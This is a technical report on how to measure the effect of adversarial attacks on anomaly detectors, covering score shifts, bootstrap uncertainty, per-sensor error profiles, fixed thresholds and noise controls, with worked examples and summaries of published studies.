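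An attacker who targets inputs near the threshold can reach the one-sided bound. Suppose the density of anomaly scores has its maximum, 0.4, just above τ. About 4% of anomalies then lie within 0.1 above τ. Moving them just below τ lowers their scores by 0.05 on average, so W is 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. The bound is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.002) = 0.04, which equals the fall in the detection rate. Lowering every anomaly's score by 0.002 gives the same W but reduces the detection rate by only 0.0008, a fiftieth as much.

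The bound is loose for most shifts, as Gaunt and Li (2022) also point out in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*. If clean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the bound for a W of 0.1 allows the detection rate to change by up to 28 percentage points, but shifting every score by 0.1 changes it by at most 4. Once W exceeds about 1.25 standard deviations, the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the change. A large W also doesn't imply that the detection rate has changed.

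### How certain is a measured shift?

For a fixed detector and a fixed set of attacked inputs, the shift is known exactly, but it could differ on other inputs. This uncertainty is usually estimated with the *bootstrap*, which involves drawing a new sample of inputs from the test set with replacement, recalculating the shift, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

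The evaluator should resample whole pairs, keeping each clean score with its attacked score. If clean scores vary widely but an attack raises each of them by exactly 0.3, resampling pairs gives a shift of 0.3 every time, while resampling the clean and attacked scores separately gives a wide and misleading range. For the five inputs in the example, resampling pairs gives an interval for W of about 0.54 to 1.82. Most of that width comes from variation in how often input 5 is drawn.

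The bootstrap can fail for W when the attack has no effect. W can't be negative, so random differences between two samples from the same distribution push it above 0. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) explains that, for a version of W that averages over many directions, the ordinary bootstrap breaks down when the two distributions are equal. A robust detector could come close to this case. *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) found that the ordinary bootstrap also fails when scores can take only a limited number of values, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10. Drawing samples smaller than the original data set fixes this problem, but evaluators then have to choose the sample size.

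A permutation test avoids the problem if the evaluator only wants to know whether the scores shifted at all. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) analyses such tests for W with two independent samples. For paired scores, the evaluator can instead randomly swap the clean and attacked labels within each pair and check how often W is at least as large as the observed value. Five pairs allow only 32 combinations of swaps, and two of them give a W of 1.02, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. Even though every score rose, five inputs are too few to reach the conventional 5% level.

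### Resampling time series in blocks

Scores in a time series depend on their neighbours, because faults last for a while and detectors often score overlapping windows. If a score is the average of the last 100 independent errors, 10,000 consecutive scores contain about as much information about the mean as 100 independent ones. Treating all 10,000 as independent would make the confidence interval for the mean about ten times too narrow.

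The *block bootstrap* draws runs of consecutive time steps instead of single steps, which preserves the dependence within each run. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) describes the method and a variant by Politis and Romano in which block length varies at random. For a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator should use the same blocks for both sets of scores. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this to compare two forecasting methods, using blocks of 20 points and 2,000 resamples, and states that its intervals are too narrow if the dependence lasts longer than 20 points.

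*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) tested the block bootstrap on simulated series of 100 and 400 forecast scores. When the scores were correlated over time, its intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to the intended one than the ordinary bootstrap's did, especially when the correlation was strong. The block lengths were one, two and three times the rounded-down fourth root of the series length, or 4, 8 and 12 for 400 scores. The same rule would give blocks of 10 to 30 for 10,000 scores, which is too short for a detector with a 100-step window, because scores 50 steps apart still share half their readings. Blocks for such a detector should be at least as long as the window, and preferably several times longer.

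Data from several machines or sensors add another layer of dependence. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* uses 36 test periods from nine series. Resampling the periods as if they were independent gives intervals that are too narrow, so the paper also resamples whole series, though nine is a small number. Its main test randomly flips the sign of each series' average difference, much like swapping the labels within pairs. In the satellite study by Tariq and colleagues, the error rose in all ten subsystems, so the same test would give a p-value of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. This assumes the subsystems are independent, which is doubtful for parts of one satellite.

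Repeated rows in a table cause a similar problem. If identical inputs receive the same perturbation, their scores change by the same amount, so 500 copies of a row carry no more information about the shift than one. Deng examined 690 anomaly detection data sets and found that 355 had test rows that exactly matched training rows. Counting each distinct row once instead of every copy changed AUROC by at least 0.05 on 50 to 61 of the data sets, depending on the detector. An evaluator can resample each distinct row together with all its copies, and should state whether the average shift counts every copy or each distinct row once.

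## What do the underlying errors show that a single score does not?

An anomaly score often combines dozens or thousands of separate errors, one for each sensor, time step or pixel. Very different changes in those errors can shift the score by the same amount, so the size of the shift does not show which errors changed.

### Mean, sum and maximum

Suppose a detector monitors 50 sensors, each with a normalised error of 1.

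| Change in the errors | Mean | Sum | Maximum | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| One sensor rises by 5 | 1.1 | 55 | 6.0 | 1.70 |
| Every sensor rises by 0.1 | 1.1 | 55 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Half rise by 0.5, half fall by 0.5 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Raising one sensor's error by 5 raises the mean error across 50 sensors by only 0.1, the same as raising every sensor's error by 0.1. An engineer would treat these cases differently, since a jump in one sensor's error suggests a broken or compromised instrument, while a small rise in all of them looks more like a change in the plant's workload.

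If the error on one of 50 sensors jumps by 5, the sum of the errors rises by 5 and the mean by 0.1, but the sum is no more sensitive than the mean. It is always 50 times the mean, so its normal variation is also 50 times larger. If the errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the jump moves both by about 0.7 of their own standard deviations, which is easy to miss. The two behave differently only when the number of sensors changes. If one sensor goes offline, the sum falls by 2% and the mean stays the same.

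The maximum shows the jump clearly but is less sensitive to small, widespread changes. Raising all 50 errors by 0.5 moves the mean by 3.5 of its standard deviations, but raises the maximum by only half of one sensor's standard deviation. The maximum also depends only on the largest error, so once one error is at 6, the other 49 could climb to 5.9 without changing it.

None of these statistics changes when two sensors swap errors. If an attacker lowers the tank level's error from 6 to 1 and raises the inflow's error from 1 to 6, all four columns stay the same, and an operator who relies on the score has no reason to look at the tank. A plot of the errors by sensor shows the swap.

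Taking absolute values or squares also discards the sign of an error, so a tank level reading 3 cm above its forecast looks the same as one 3 cm below. Even a signed error gives only the difference between the reading and the forecast, and an attacker may be able to change both. In the earlier false-alarm attack on the tank, more than half of the rise in the level error came from the shifted forecast. Storing readings and forecasts separately lets an evaluator see how much of the attack's effect came through the model's forecasts.

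### Errors across an image and over time

Averaging over pixels dilutes errors even more than averaging over sensors. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If a scratch covers 100 pixels and raises the squared error of each by 1, the mean rises by 0.002. An attack that raises every pixel's squared error by 0.002 raises the mean by the same amount, but a heat map of the errors would show the scratch as a bright line and the attack as a faint haze.

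For time series, the equivalent is a plot of the error at each time step. Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci made such a plot in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments* for an autoencoder monitoring a simulated water network. The test data included 407 samples recorded during cyberattacks on the network. The researchers used PGD to lower the errors of these samples, with no limit on how much the samples could change, and plotted the errors before and after against the threshold. Most errors fell below the threshold, but some had started so high that PGD stalled before reaching it.

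The clean errors matter for interpreting their success rates. With all 51 input values under the attacker's control, evasion failed on 22.7% of the samples. With only one, it failed on 60.9%, so the other 39.1% of the cyberattacks went undetected. The average change needed in that case was about 0.000000005, far smaller than one step of the attack, so most of those undetected samples were probably below the threshold before any tampering. If so, the attack on all 51 values hid about 63% of the samples that the detector had originally caught, and the apparent success rate of 77% overstates its effect.

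### Why an anomaly can have a low error

Error plots are only useful if anomalies produce large errors, and they sometimes don't. The proof by Bouman and Heskes that linear autoencoders can fail in this way starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training data vary most. Put the main directions in the columns of a matrix V. After centring the data, PCA reconstructs an input x as

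x̂ = x V Vᵀ

Now take any point a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of coordinates along those directions. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

â = c Vᵀ V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

The reconstruction is perfect for every c, so the point a can be arbitrarily far from the training data. A fully trained linear autoencoder has the same weakness. Its encoder is VC for some invertible matrix C and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, so their product is again VVᵀ.

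Suppose two sensors normally agree and both read between 1 and 3. The autoencoder stores their average and uses it to rebuild both readings. If both sensors read 100, the average is 100 and the error is zero. If they read 3 and 1, the autoencoder rebuilds both as 2, and the mean squared error is 1. The error depends on how much the sensors disagree, not on how extreme their readings are.

Most modern autoencoders are non-linear, but many use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can extrapolate in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell curve and found that they could reconstruct points well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the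 normal region. Sigmoid units, which level off at extreme values, largely avoided this problem, but a sigmoid network trained on two clusters of normal data also produced low errors in a band between them.

They found similar gaps in an image autoencoder that compressed handwritten digits to a code of two numbers. They decoded points from across the space of codes into images, then measured how well the network reconstructed each image.

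| Digits used for training | Artificial image | Its error | Lowest error on a normal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | resembles none of the three | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | mixes features of both | 0.022 | 1.61 |

The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, but that mean could not exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so these figures are probably sums. Either way, the network reconstructed the artificial images far better than any normal digit.

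The failure occurred only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Low-error regions sometimes vanished after one round of training and reappeared after the next. One such region corresponded to a slanted 1, which is an acceptable digit. The artificial images came from the network's decoder, with no limit on how they could differ from a real image. They show that blind spots exist, but not that an attacker limited to small perturbations could move a given anomaly into one. For networks with larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest using PGD to search for blind spots before relying on the detector.

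Contaminated training data can also lead to low errors on anomalies. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl, 2019) found that when the training set contains a few outliers, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them too as training continues. An evaluator with some labelled anomalies could detect this by plotting the anomalies' errors after each round of training.

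These failures make a drop in reconstruction error ambiguous. The attack may have made the anomaly resemble normal data, or moved it into a region unlike normal data that the model still reconstructs well.

### Which errors a defence changes

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, studied evasion using data from a water-plant testbed. They altered sensor readings recorded during staged physical attacks so that those periods looked normal. Their defence, APAE, adjusts the autoencoder's internal representation of each input to find a closer reconstruction. It also rescales each sensor's error relative to its typical size, so that sensors the model always reconstructs badly do not dominate the score.

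*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* notes that the APAE tests altered only anomalies, and retests the defence with attacks on both normal images and anomalies. On handwritten digits, APAE's AUROC under PGD was 0.104, only slightly better than no defence and well below ordinary adversarial training. PrincipaLS, the paper's own module for rebuilding the internal code, did best. These AUROCs rank the defences but don't show whether a defence kept the errors of normal images low, those of anomalies high, or both.

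In the paper's error histograms for the digit 0, PGD raised the errors for normal examples and lowered those for anomalies until the undefended model made wrong predictions. Adversarial training brought the errors for normal examples back down, but they still overlapped with those for anomalies. PrincipaLS mainly raised the errors for anomalies, so a gap remained even though the errors for normal examples also rose.

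That difference would affect how an operator uses the two detectors. Adversarial training might keep false alarms low at an old threshold but miss many anomalies, while PrincipaLS might need a new threshold. The histograms cover only one digit, so the balance could differ for other digits.

The reconstructed images help explain the histograms. In a test with 2 as the normal digit, the undefended autoencoder produced decent copies of both attacked 2s and other attacked digits, so the gap between their errors was too small. PrincipaLS turned every input into a 2, so only real 2s had low errors.

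It also matters which error the attacker targets. A detector has only the altered image, so its score is the difference between that image and its reconstruction. An evaluator could mistakenly attack the difference between the *clean* image and the reconstruction, or just push the internal code away from its original position. The paper tried all three on handwritten digits:

| Quantity attacked with PGD | AUROC, no defence | AUROC, adversarial training |
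|---|---|---|
| Altered image against its reconstruction | 0.051 | 0.357 |
| Clean image against the reconstruction | 0.106 | 0.863 |
| Internal code against its original position | 0.773 | 0.914 |

Attacking the error that the detector uses shows that adversarial training had not solved most of the problem. An evaluator who attacked the clean-image difference instead would wrongly conclude that it had.

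### AI-generated images and two kinds of error

Some detectors of AI-generated images treat a low reconstruction error, rather than a high one, as a sign that an image is generated. Many image generators produce a compressed code, which the decoder of an autoencoder turns into pixels. That autoencoder usually reconstructs the generator's images more accurately than it does photographs. To pass off a generated image as a photograph, an attacker therefore has to raise its error.

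Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three of these detectors in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. All three detectors measure error with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. AEROBLADE uses the error directly. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy of the image, and RDD also compares with a rotated copy. The test set contained 300 images from three generators and 100 photographs, and the researchers altered only the generated images.

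One attack pushed an image's internal code away from its original position, while the other directly raised the LPIPS difference between the altered image and its reconstruction. When the attacks could change each pixel by up to 3/255 or 4/255, AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or lower for all three detectors. The direct attack was more effective, as in the tests on handwritten digits. The attacks also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the one the attacker had targeted.

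The study does not give the average reconstruction errors before and after the attacks, so the size of the increase is unknown. AUROC shows only that the altered images no longer tended to have lower errors than photographs. The paper's LPIPS values of about 0.24 and 0.38 for the two attacks at 3/255 compare the altered images with the originals, so they measure how visible the tampering was, not how much the reconstruction error changed.

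These detectors also lose information when they combine errors. Each can use several autoencoders and take the smallest error, since one of them may match the generator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a matching autoencoder gives a generated image an error of 0.010 and a photograph 0.020, while a newer autoencoder gives both 0.008. The smallest error is then 0.008 for both images, so it no longer distinguishes them. Demchenko and colleagues suggest that the combination sometimes did worse than the best single autoencoder for a similar reason, because newer autoencoders generally produce lower errors for all images.

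Keeping a second kind of error separate turned out to be useful. The full version of RDD also measures how accurately the generator can remove noise from an image's internal code. On 100 Midjourney images, this error was almost useless at first (AUROC near 0.5) but became more reliable as the attack grew stronger. The perturbation moved images away from the kind that the generator handles well, and the noise-removal error reflected this shift. Adding this error made the full detector more robust to the attack on the internal code and, to a much smaller degree, to the direct attack. The experiment did not test an attacker who knew about the second error and tried to control both.

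### Errors between the layers of a classifier

A neural network processes an input in layers, so an evaluator can also measure how an attack's effect grows from one layer to the next. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) measured this growth in image classifiers to detect attacks on them, so its results do not show how well a fault or intrusion detector withstands attack.

Write z_k for the output of layer k, which has D_k values. For an image x and an altered copy x′, the change at that layer and its growth by the next layer are

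d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k

A_k = d_{k+1} / (d_k + a small constant)

Yun and colleagues first measured A_k for harmless alterations (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise). For each pair of neighbouring layers, they set a limit at the mean plus three standard deviations. They then checked how often an altered image exceeded at least one limit, across four networks and three sets of photographs.

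| | Harmless alterations | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Images exceeding at least one limit | 3.57% | 87.51% |

For attacked images, the largest A_k made up 70.17% of the total on average. Averaging over all layers would dilute this concentrated change, just as averaging over 50 sensors dilutes a jump in one. The location of the largest growth also varied, so monitoring a single fixed layer would not solve the problem. The largest growth was usually at the last step on CIFAR-10, but at the first step for two of the four networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

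Calculating A_k requires the clean image, which an evaluator has but an operator does not. For use in practice, Yun and colleagues train small networks to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last one. If e is the list of reconstruction errors for K layers, the score is

RT = [log K − H(softmax(e))] · log(mean of e)

Softmax turns the errors into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy H is largest when those shares are equal. The bracket is zero when all layers have the same error and grows when one layer dominates. For four layers with errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2, RT is 0. With errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8, the mean is still 2 but RT is 0.95. The score reflects some of the pattern across layers that the mean misses, but it does not show which layer was responsible. It also depends on the scale of the errors. If their mean is below 1, the logarithm is negative, and concentrating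 the error in one layer lowers the score.

### Causes and scales

A large error can show that an image has changed, but not whether the cause was an attacker or a poor camera. Yun and colleagues combined RT with a test of how stable the classifier's output is, and set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless images. The combined detector flagged 78.78% of harmless images after heavy pixelation and 35.00% after random noise. Setting a new threshold for each type of image brought these rates back to about 5%.

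The location of an error can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the autoencoder stores the average of two sensors. If both read 2 and an attacker changes the first reading to 4, the average becomes 3 and the autoencoder rebuilds both readings as 3. Each sensor now has an error of 1, even though the attacker never touched the second. Forecasting models that use related sensors can spread errors similarly, because a false reading from one sensor affects the forecasts for others. A plot of errors by sensor shows where readings differed from the model's output, but finding the altered sensor requires a comparison with the original readings or an independent measurement.

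Error sizes are also hard to compare between models. For a 784-pixel image, summing the squared errors gives a score 784 times as large as averaging them does, even if the models are identical. Even when two models use the same formula, the more accurate one has smaller errors to begin with, so the same absolute increase is larger as a ratio. This happened with some of the CLMPPCA models in the satellite study.

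Dividing each sensor's error by its usual spread on clean, normal data makes comparisons more meaningful, but it can exaggerate changes in sensors that rarely vary. A valve that stayed shut throughout the validation period may have an error spread close to zero. The first time it opens, even for routine maintenance, its normalised error could be larger than that of any attacked sensor. Evaluators can prevent this by setting a minimum spread for each sensor, based on the instrument's precision. They should also report the raw errors alongside the normalised ones.

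## What makes a before-and-after comparison fair?

Score shifts and error profiles both compare a detector's output on clean inputs with its output on attacked ones. The difference measures the attack's effect only if everything else, including the threshold τ, stays the same.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

The evaluator should choose τ on clean data and use the same value for both runs. In the earlier bell-curve example, normal scores have a mean of 0, anomaly scores have a mean of 3.29, both have a standard deviation of 1, and τ = 3. Suppose 1% of inputs are anomalies, and an attack either raises all scores by 2 or lowers them all by 2. The table shows the results with τ fixed and with τ chosen again by applying the same percentile rule to the attacked normal scores.

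| Scores | τ | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 0.61 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| +2, τ fixed | 3 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| +2, τ chosen again | 5 | 0.61 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| −2, τ fixed | 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 |
| −2, τ chosen again | 1 | 0.61 | 0.001 | 0.70 |

At the deployed threshold, one attack causes false alarms on 16% of normal inputs and the other hides nearly all the anomalies. With a new threshold, both attacks seem to have no effect.

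Searching for the threshold with the best F1 hides a uniform shift in the same way. *Detecting the Undetectable* reports best F1 for every model so that a poor threshold rule doesn't distort the comparison. That is reasonable for ranking detectors on clean data, but not for measuring how an attack affects a deployed one. The top-k rule in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* has the same problem, because it always flags as many time points as there are real anomalies.

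Some deployed detectors update the threshold τ as new scores arrive. For these, the evaluator should hold the update rule constant rather than the value of τ, and let the rule update τ from the attacked scores as it would in operation.

The choice of τ can change the results as much as an attack can. *Diff-DDoS* (2026), a study of attacks on 5G networks, describes a detector that ranked SMS-flooding attacks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Its F1 was 4.82% at τ = 0.5, because most attacks scored below 0.5. Lowering τ to 0.05, a value chosen on separate attack examples, raised F1 to 99.55% without changing any score. An evaluator who changed τ between two runs could mistake a jump like this for the effect of a defence.

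The clean data used to set τ should also be new to the model. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold to flag about 2% of held-out clean images, because a defender can't know in advance what attacks will look like. Training images are unsuitable for this. PatchCore, for example, scores an image by its distance from stored pieces of the training images, so those images score lower than new normal ones. In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026) found that a threshold based on PatchCore's training scores flagged many normal test images.

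They found a similar problem with Dinomaly, another detector of product defects. Its F1 on MVTec AD fell from 0.99 with a threshold chosen using test labels to 0.87 with one based on normal training data. Accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.79, while recall with the second threshold was 1.00. These figures imply false alarms on roughly three quarters of the defect-free images, although the 97.5th-percentile rule should flag only 2.5% of them.

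### Test labels and the share of anomalies

A threshold chosen with test labels can also depend heavily on which anomalies have labels. When Cools and colleagues left two kinds of surface damage out of the tile images used to choose the threshold τ, the detector missed 28 of 30 anomalies. They say they chose τ by maximising AUROC, but AUROC does not depend on τ, so their exact rule is unclear. Still, a threshold tuned on examples of one attack could fail in the same way against another.

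Test labels and a larger share of anomalies in the test set can both inflate F1. *Anomaly Detection* (Fourure, Javaid and colleagues, 2021) shows both effects with a one-class support vector machine, a standard detector that learns a boundary around normal data. These are the paper's results on a set of network connections. The shares of anomalies and the F1 for flagging everything were calculated for this report.

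| Test set | Basis for τ | Share of anomalies | F1 | F1 for flagging everything | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all data | training data | 20% | 0.102 | 0.33 | 0.736 |
| 20% of normal data, all anomalies | share of anomalies in the test set | 55% | 0.762 | 0.71 | 0.735 |
| 5% of normal data, all anomalies | share of anomalies in the test set | 83% | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.735 |
| 5% of normal data, all anomalies | best F1 on the test set | 83% | 0.971 | 0.91 | 0.737 |

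F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.97 while AUROC barely changed. In the last row, searching for the best threshold added only 0.03. An F1 of 0.940 is only slightly better than the 0.91 that flagging every input would have given.

An attack test should use the same inputs before and after. If the evaluator drops the anomalies on which the attack failed, the share of anomalies falls, and F1 can change even if no score does. Fourure and colleagues recommend AUROC instead of F1. AUROC avoids this problem, but it does not change when every score shifts by the same amount.

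### Aiming the attack at the score

A weak attack makes a detector look robust. Suppose a detector rounds its score to one decimal place. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded score the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move the input. The measured shift is 0, even if an attacker who tried random changes and kept the best one could raise the score by 5.

An attack can also fail because it targets the wrong quantity, such as an autoencoder's internal code instead of the reconstruction error used as the score.

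A full test raises the scores of normal inputs and lowers those of anomalies, with separate results for each. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) ran PGD in both directions against five leading detectors on photographs of toothbrushes, with a budget of 2/255. AUROC fell to 0 for all five, so the defective brushes scored lower than the normal ones. If the evaluation also covers heat maps, the attack should target those too. Nafez and colleagues raise the score of each normal pixel and lower that of each defective one.

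Some anomaly scores are hard to differentiate, so an attacker who needs gradients must use a differentiable substitute. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* trains a small network to predict the anomaly score of each image patch and uses that network's gradient to guide PGD. If such an attack does little damage, the reason may be an inaccurate substitute rather than a robust detector.

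Using several attacks reduces the risk that one of them fails unnoticed. *RODEO* (2025) uses PGD with 1,000 steps and 10 random starts, AutoAttack, and Adaptive AutoAttack, which adjusts to the model and the test data. For each input, the evaluator can keep whichever result helps the attacker most.

The results should also cover a range of budgets. Here are invented figures for the share of an input's margin that a false-alarm attack uses up, taking the median over normal inputs:

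| Budget ε | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 400% | 120% |

At ε = 0.1 the detectors look equally robust, but A withstands small changes better than B does and large ones worse. Testing a range of budgets also helps reveal a faulty attack. An attacker with a larger budget can always make a smaller change, so the best attack should never do less damage as ε grows. If the measured damage falls, the attack has missed a more damaging change.

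### Random noise and harmless changes

Scores can change a lot under attack because the attacker chose the changes well, or because the detector reacts strongly to any change. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size helps to separate these explanations. PGD often changes many readings by the full ε, so the noise should move each reading up or down by ε at random. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε would be only half as large on average.

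In the earlier water-plant example, an attacker who altered 60 past readings could shift the forecast by 1.2 cm. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by only about 0.15 cm, because random changes partly cancel and their typical effect grows with the square root of the number of readings. If noise moves a real detector's scores almost as much as PGD does, either the detector is fragile even to ordinary disturbances or the attack is too weak.

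Another control is to test harmless changes, since new lighting or a recalibrated gauge can also change scores. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared a harmless image shift with an adversarial one in *USAD* (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection). Their method tests whether a batch of images differs from a clean reference set. It uses two statistics, which measure how widely a classifier's internal features spread and how they respond to small random noise.

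The harmless batches came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs resembling the CIFAR-10 images used to train the classifier. The attacked batches contained CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD with ε = 4/255.

| | Feature spread | Response to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless batches flagged | 9.75% | 7.77% |
| Attacked batches flagged | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked batches flagged when τ allows 1% of harmless batches | 99.93% | 99.57% |

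The harmless shift caused some false alarms, but the attack moved the statistics much further. A stricter threshold therefore removed most of the false alarms and still caught nearly every attacked batch.

These results are for batches of 50 images, not single images. In another experiment, with ε = 8/255 and only 10% of each batch attacked, USAD detected 65% of the batches. With one attacked image in 50, it detected 5%, about as many as it would flag by chance. CIFAR-10.1 is also a mild shift, and the attack might be harder to distinguish from fog or a dirty lens. Testing several harmless changes separately, as Yun and colleagues do for crops, flips and noise, would show which ones are hard to tell apart from an attack.

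### Is the attacked anomaly still an anomaly?

Evasion matters only if the disguised event is still dangerous. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intruder who cuts off a water supply by closing valves. The data record a closed valve as 0 and an open one as 1. Changing the 0s to 1s would fool the detector, but the valves would then be open and the water would flow.

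Their method has four steps:

1. Train the detector and several *support models*, which only separate normal inputs from anomalous ones. They recommend random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and give fairly consistent results each time they are trained.
2. Alter the anomalies in the test set until the detector classifies them as normal.
3. Discard an altered input if most support models also classify it as normal, on the assumption that it has become harmless.
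4. Calculate *empirical robustness*, the average size of the change relative to the original input, for the inputs that remain:

ER = (1/n) Σ ‖altered − original‖ / ‖original‖

The study used data from a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables to test an LSTM, which reads a series one step at a time, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters along it. Both detectors were classifiers trained on labelled anomalies, so the study provides no direct evidence about anomaly scores. The attack took up to 100 small steps and stopped as soon as the detector classified the input as normal.

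| | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies attacked | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Classified as normal after the attack | 2,652,192 (66%) | 3,007,479 (75%) |
| Of these, discarded by the support models | 270,110 (10%) | 462,023 (15%) |
| Median empirical robustness | 0.601 | 1.110 |

Perales Gómez and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is more robust, because fooling it took larger changes. CLEVER, a separate estimate of the smallest change needed, was also twice as large for this network. But the attack succeeded on more of its inputs. Empirical robustness measures the size of the changes only for anomalies where the attack succeeded, so the success rate should be reported with it.

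The ratio also depends on how close an input is to the plant's average state. The researchers standardised the data, so an input near the average has a small length. A change of length 3 gives a ratio of 0.5 for an input of length 6, but 1.5 for one of length 2.

The support models are the method's weak point, as its developers acknowledge, with F1 scores of only 0.781 and 0.844. Suppose 1,000 altered inputs fool the detector, and 900 of them are still dangerous. If the support models correctly discard 80 of the 100 harmless inputs but wrongly discard 10% of the dangerous ones, then 90 of the 170 discarded inputs, more than half, are real successes for the attacker.

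Requiring both support models to agree, as this study did, reduces such mistakes only if the models make different ones. Two tree-based models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes. Changes that fool one model often fool others too, so the filter may discard the most effective attacks. An evaluator can check for these mistakes by running the support models on unaltered anomalies. If the models already classify 12% of those as normal, discarding 10% to 15% of the altered ones is weak evidence that the attack made them harmless.

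The filter's reported effect is also surprisingly large. Empirical robustness was about twice as high without it for both detectors. But even if the 10% of the LSTM's inputs that the filter discarded had the largest changes, the median before filtering would be only the 56th percentile of the remaining inputs. The unfiltered figures may be means, which a few extreme values can inflate.

Whether the filter makes sense also depends on what the attacker controls. It makes sense when changing the data changes what the plant does, as with a command to a valve. But if the attacker only falsifies a tank's reported level, the tank can overflow while its readings look normal, and the support models would discard the attack as harmless. In that case, the evaluator should check the tank's real state rather than the altered readings.

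### How recent studies report attacks

Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, studied an attacker who cannot touch the target sensor but can alter up to five others. Their attack, BETA, picks influential sensors and uses PGD on a substitute model to hide anomalies or cause false alarms at the target. They set τ to the largest error on clean validation data, and their measures include the share of targeted sensors that the detector still classifies correctly. These are the results for Deng and Hooi's graph-based detector on air-quality data:

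| | F1 | AUPR | Share still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.979 | 0.825 | 0.857 |
| Random readings | 0.365 | 0.724 | 0.749 |
| BETA | 0.279 | 0.439 | 0.303 |

Random readings lowered F1 almost as much as BETA did, but the difference was much larger on the other two measures. However, the random test drew new values from each sensor's whole range, while BETA could change a reading by at most a tenth of that range. The average random change was therefore at least 2.5 times BETA's maximum. Random changes as small as BETA's would probably have done less damage.

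The share still correct is useful because it concerns the sensor under attack, but it combines misses with false alarms and, like accuracy, can be high for a detector that never raises an alarm. The clean figures in the table are hard to reconcile with each other, because scores that allow an F1 of 0.979 should give an AUPR of at least 0.86. Read literally, the published algorithm also sets the readings of all the other sensors to zero. This is probably a notation error, but if the code did the same, the results would exaggerate BETA's power.

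Hojjati and Armanfard tested ARTA against random noise. In one test they replaced 1% to 20% of values with extreme ones, and in another they added noise that drifted over time, with up to a tenth of the signal's power. The drifting noise did far more damage. These tests are a good noise control, but they include no attack for comparison.

| Study | Threshold | Attack | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
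| Perales Gómez and colleagues | none, uses a classifier | evasion only | support models |
| Xaviar and Ardakanian | largest clean validation error | both directions | random readings, not matched in size |
| Hojjati and Armanfard | none, averages over thresholds | none | random noise at several strengths |

### A model report

The following short report on the water plant's detector uses invented numbers.

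The score is the largest normalised error across three sensors. The evaluator set τ to 3.0, the 99th percentile of 2,000 clean validation scores, and kept it fixed. The test used 10,000 normal moments and 500 recorded during faults. PGD, with 200 steps and 10 random starts, raised the scores of normal moments and lowered those of anomalies. The attacker changed only the reported readings, so the faults continued. As controls, the evaluator added random noise and, separately, raised every pressure reading by 1 kPa to imitate a routine recalibration.

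| Condition | False positive rate | Recall | Median shift, normal | Median shift, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0% | 80% | – | – |
| Recalibrated gauge | 1.2% | 80% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random noise, ε = 0.1 | 1.4% | 79% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 6% | 62% | +0.7 | −0.7 |
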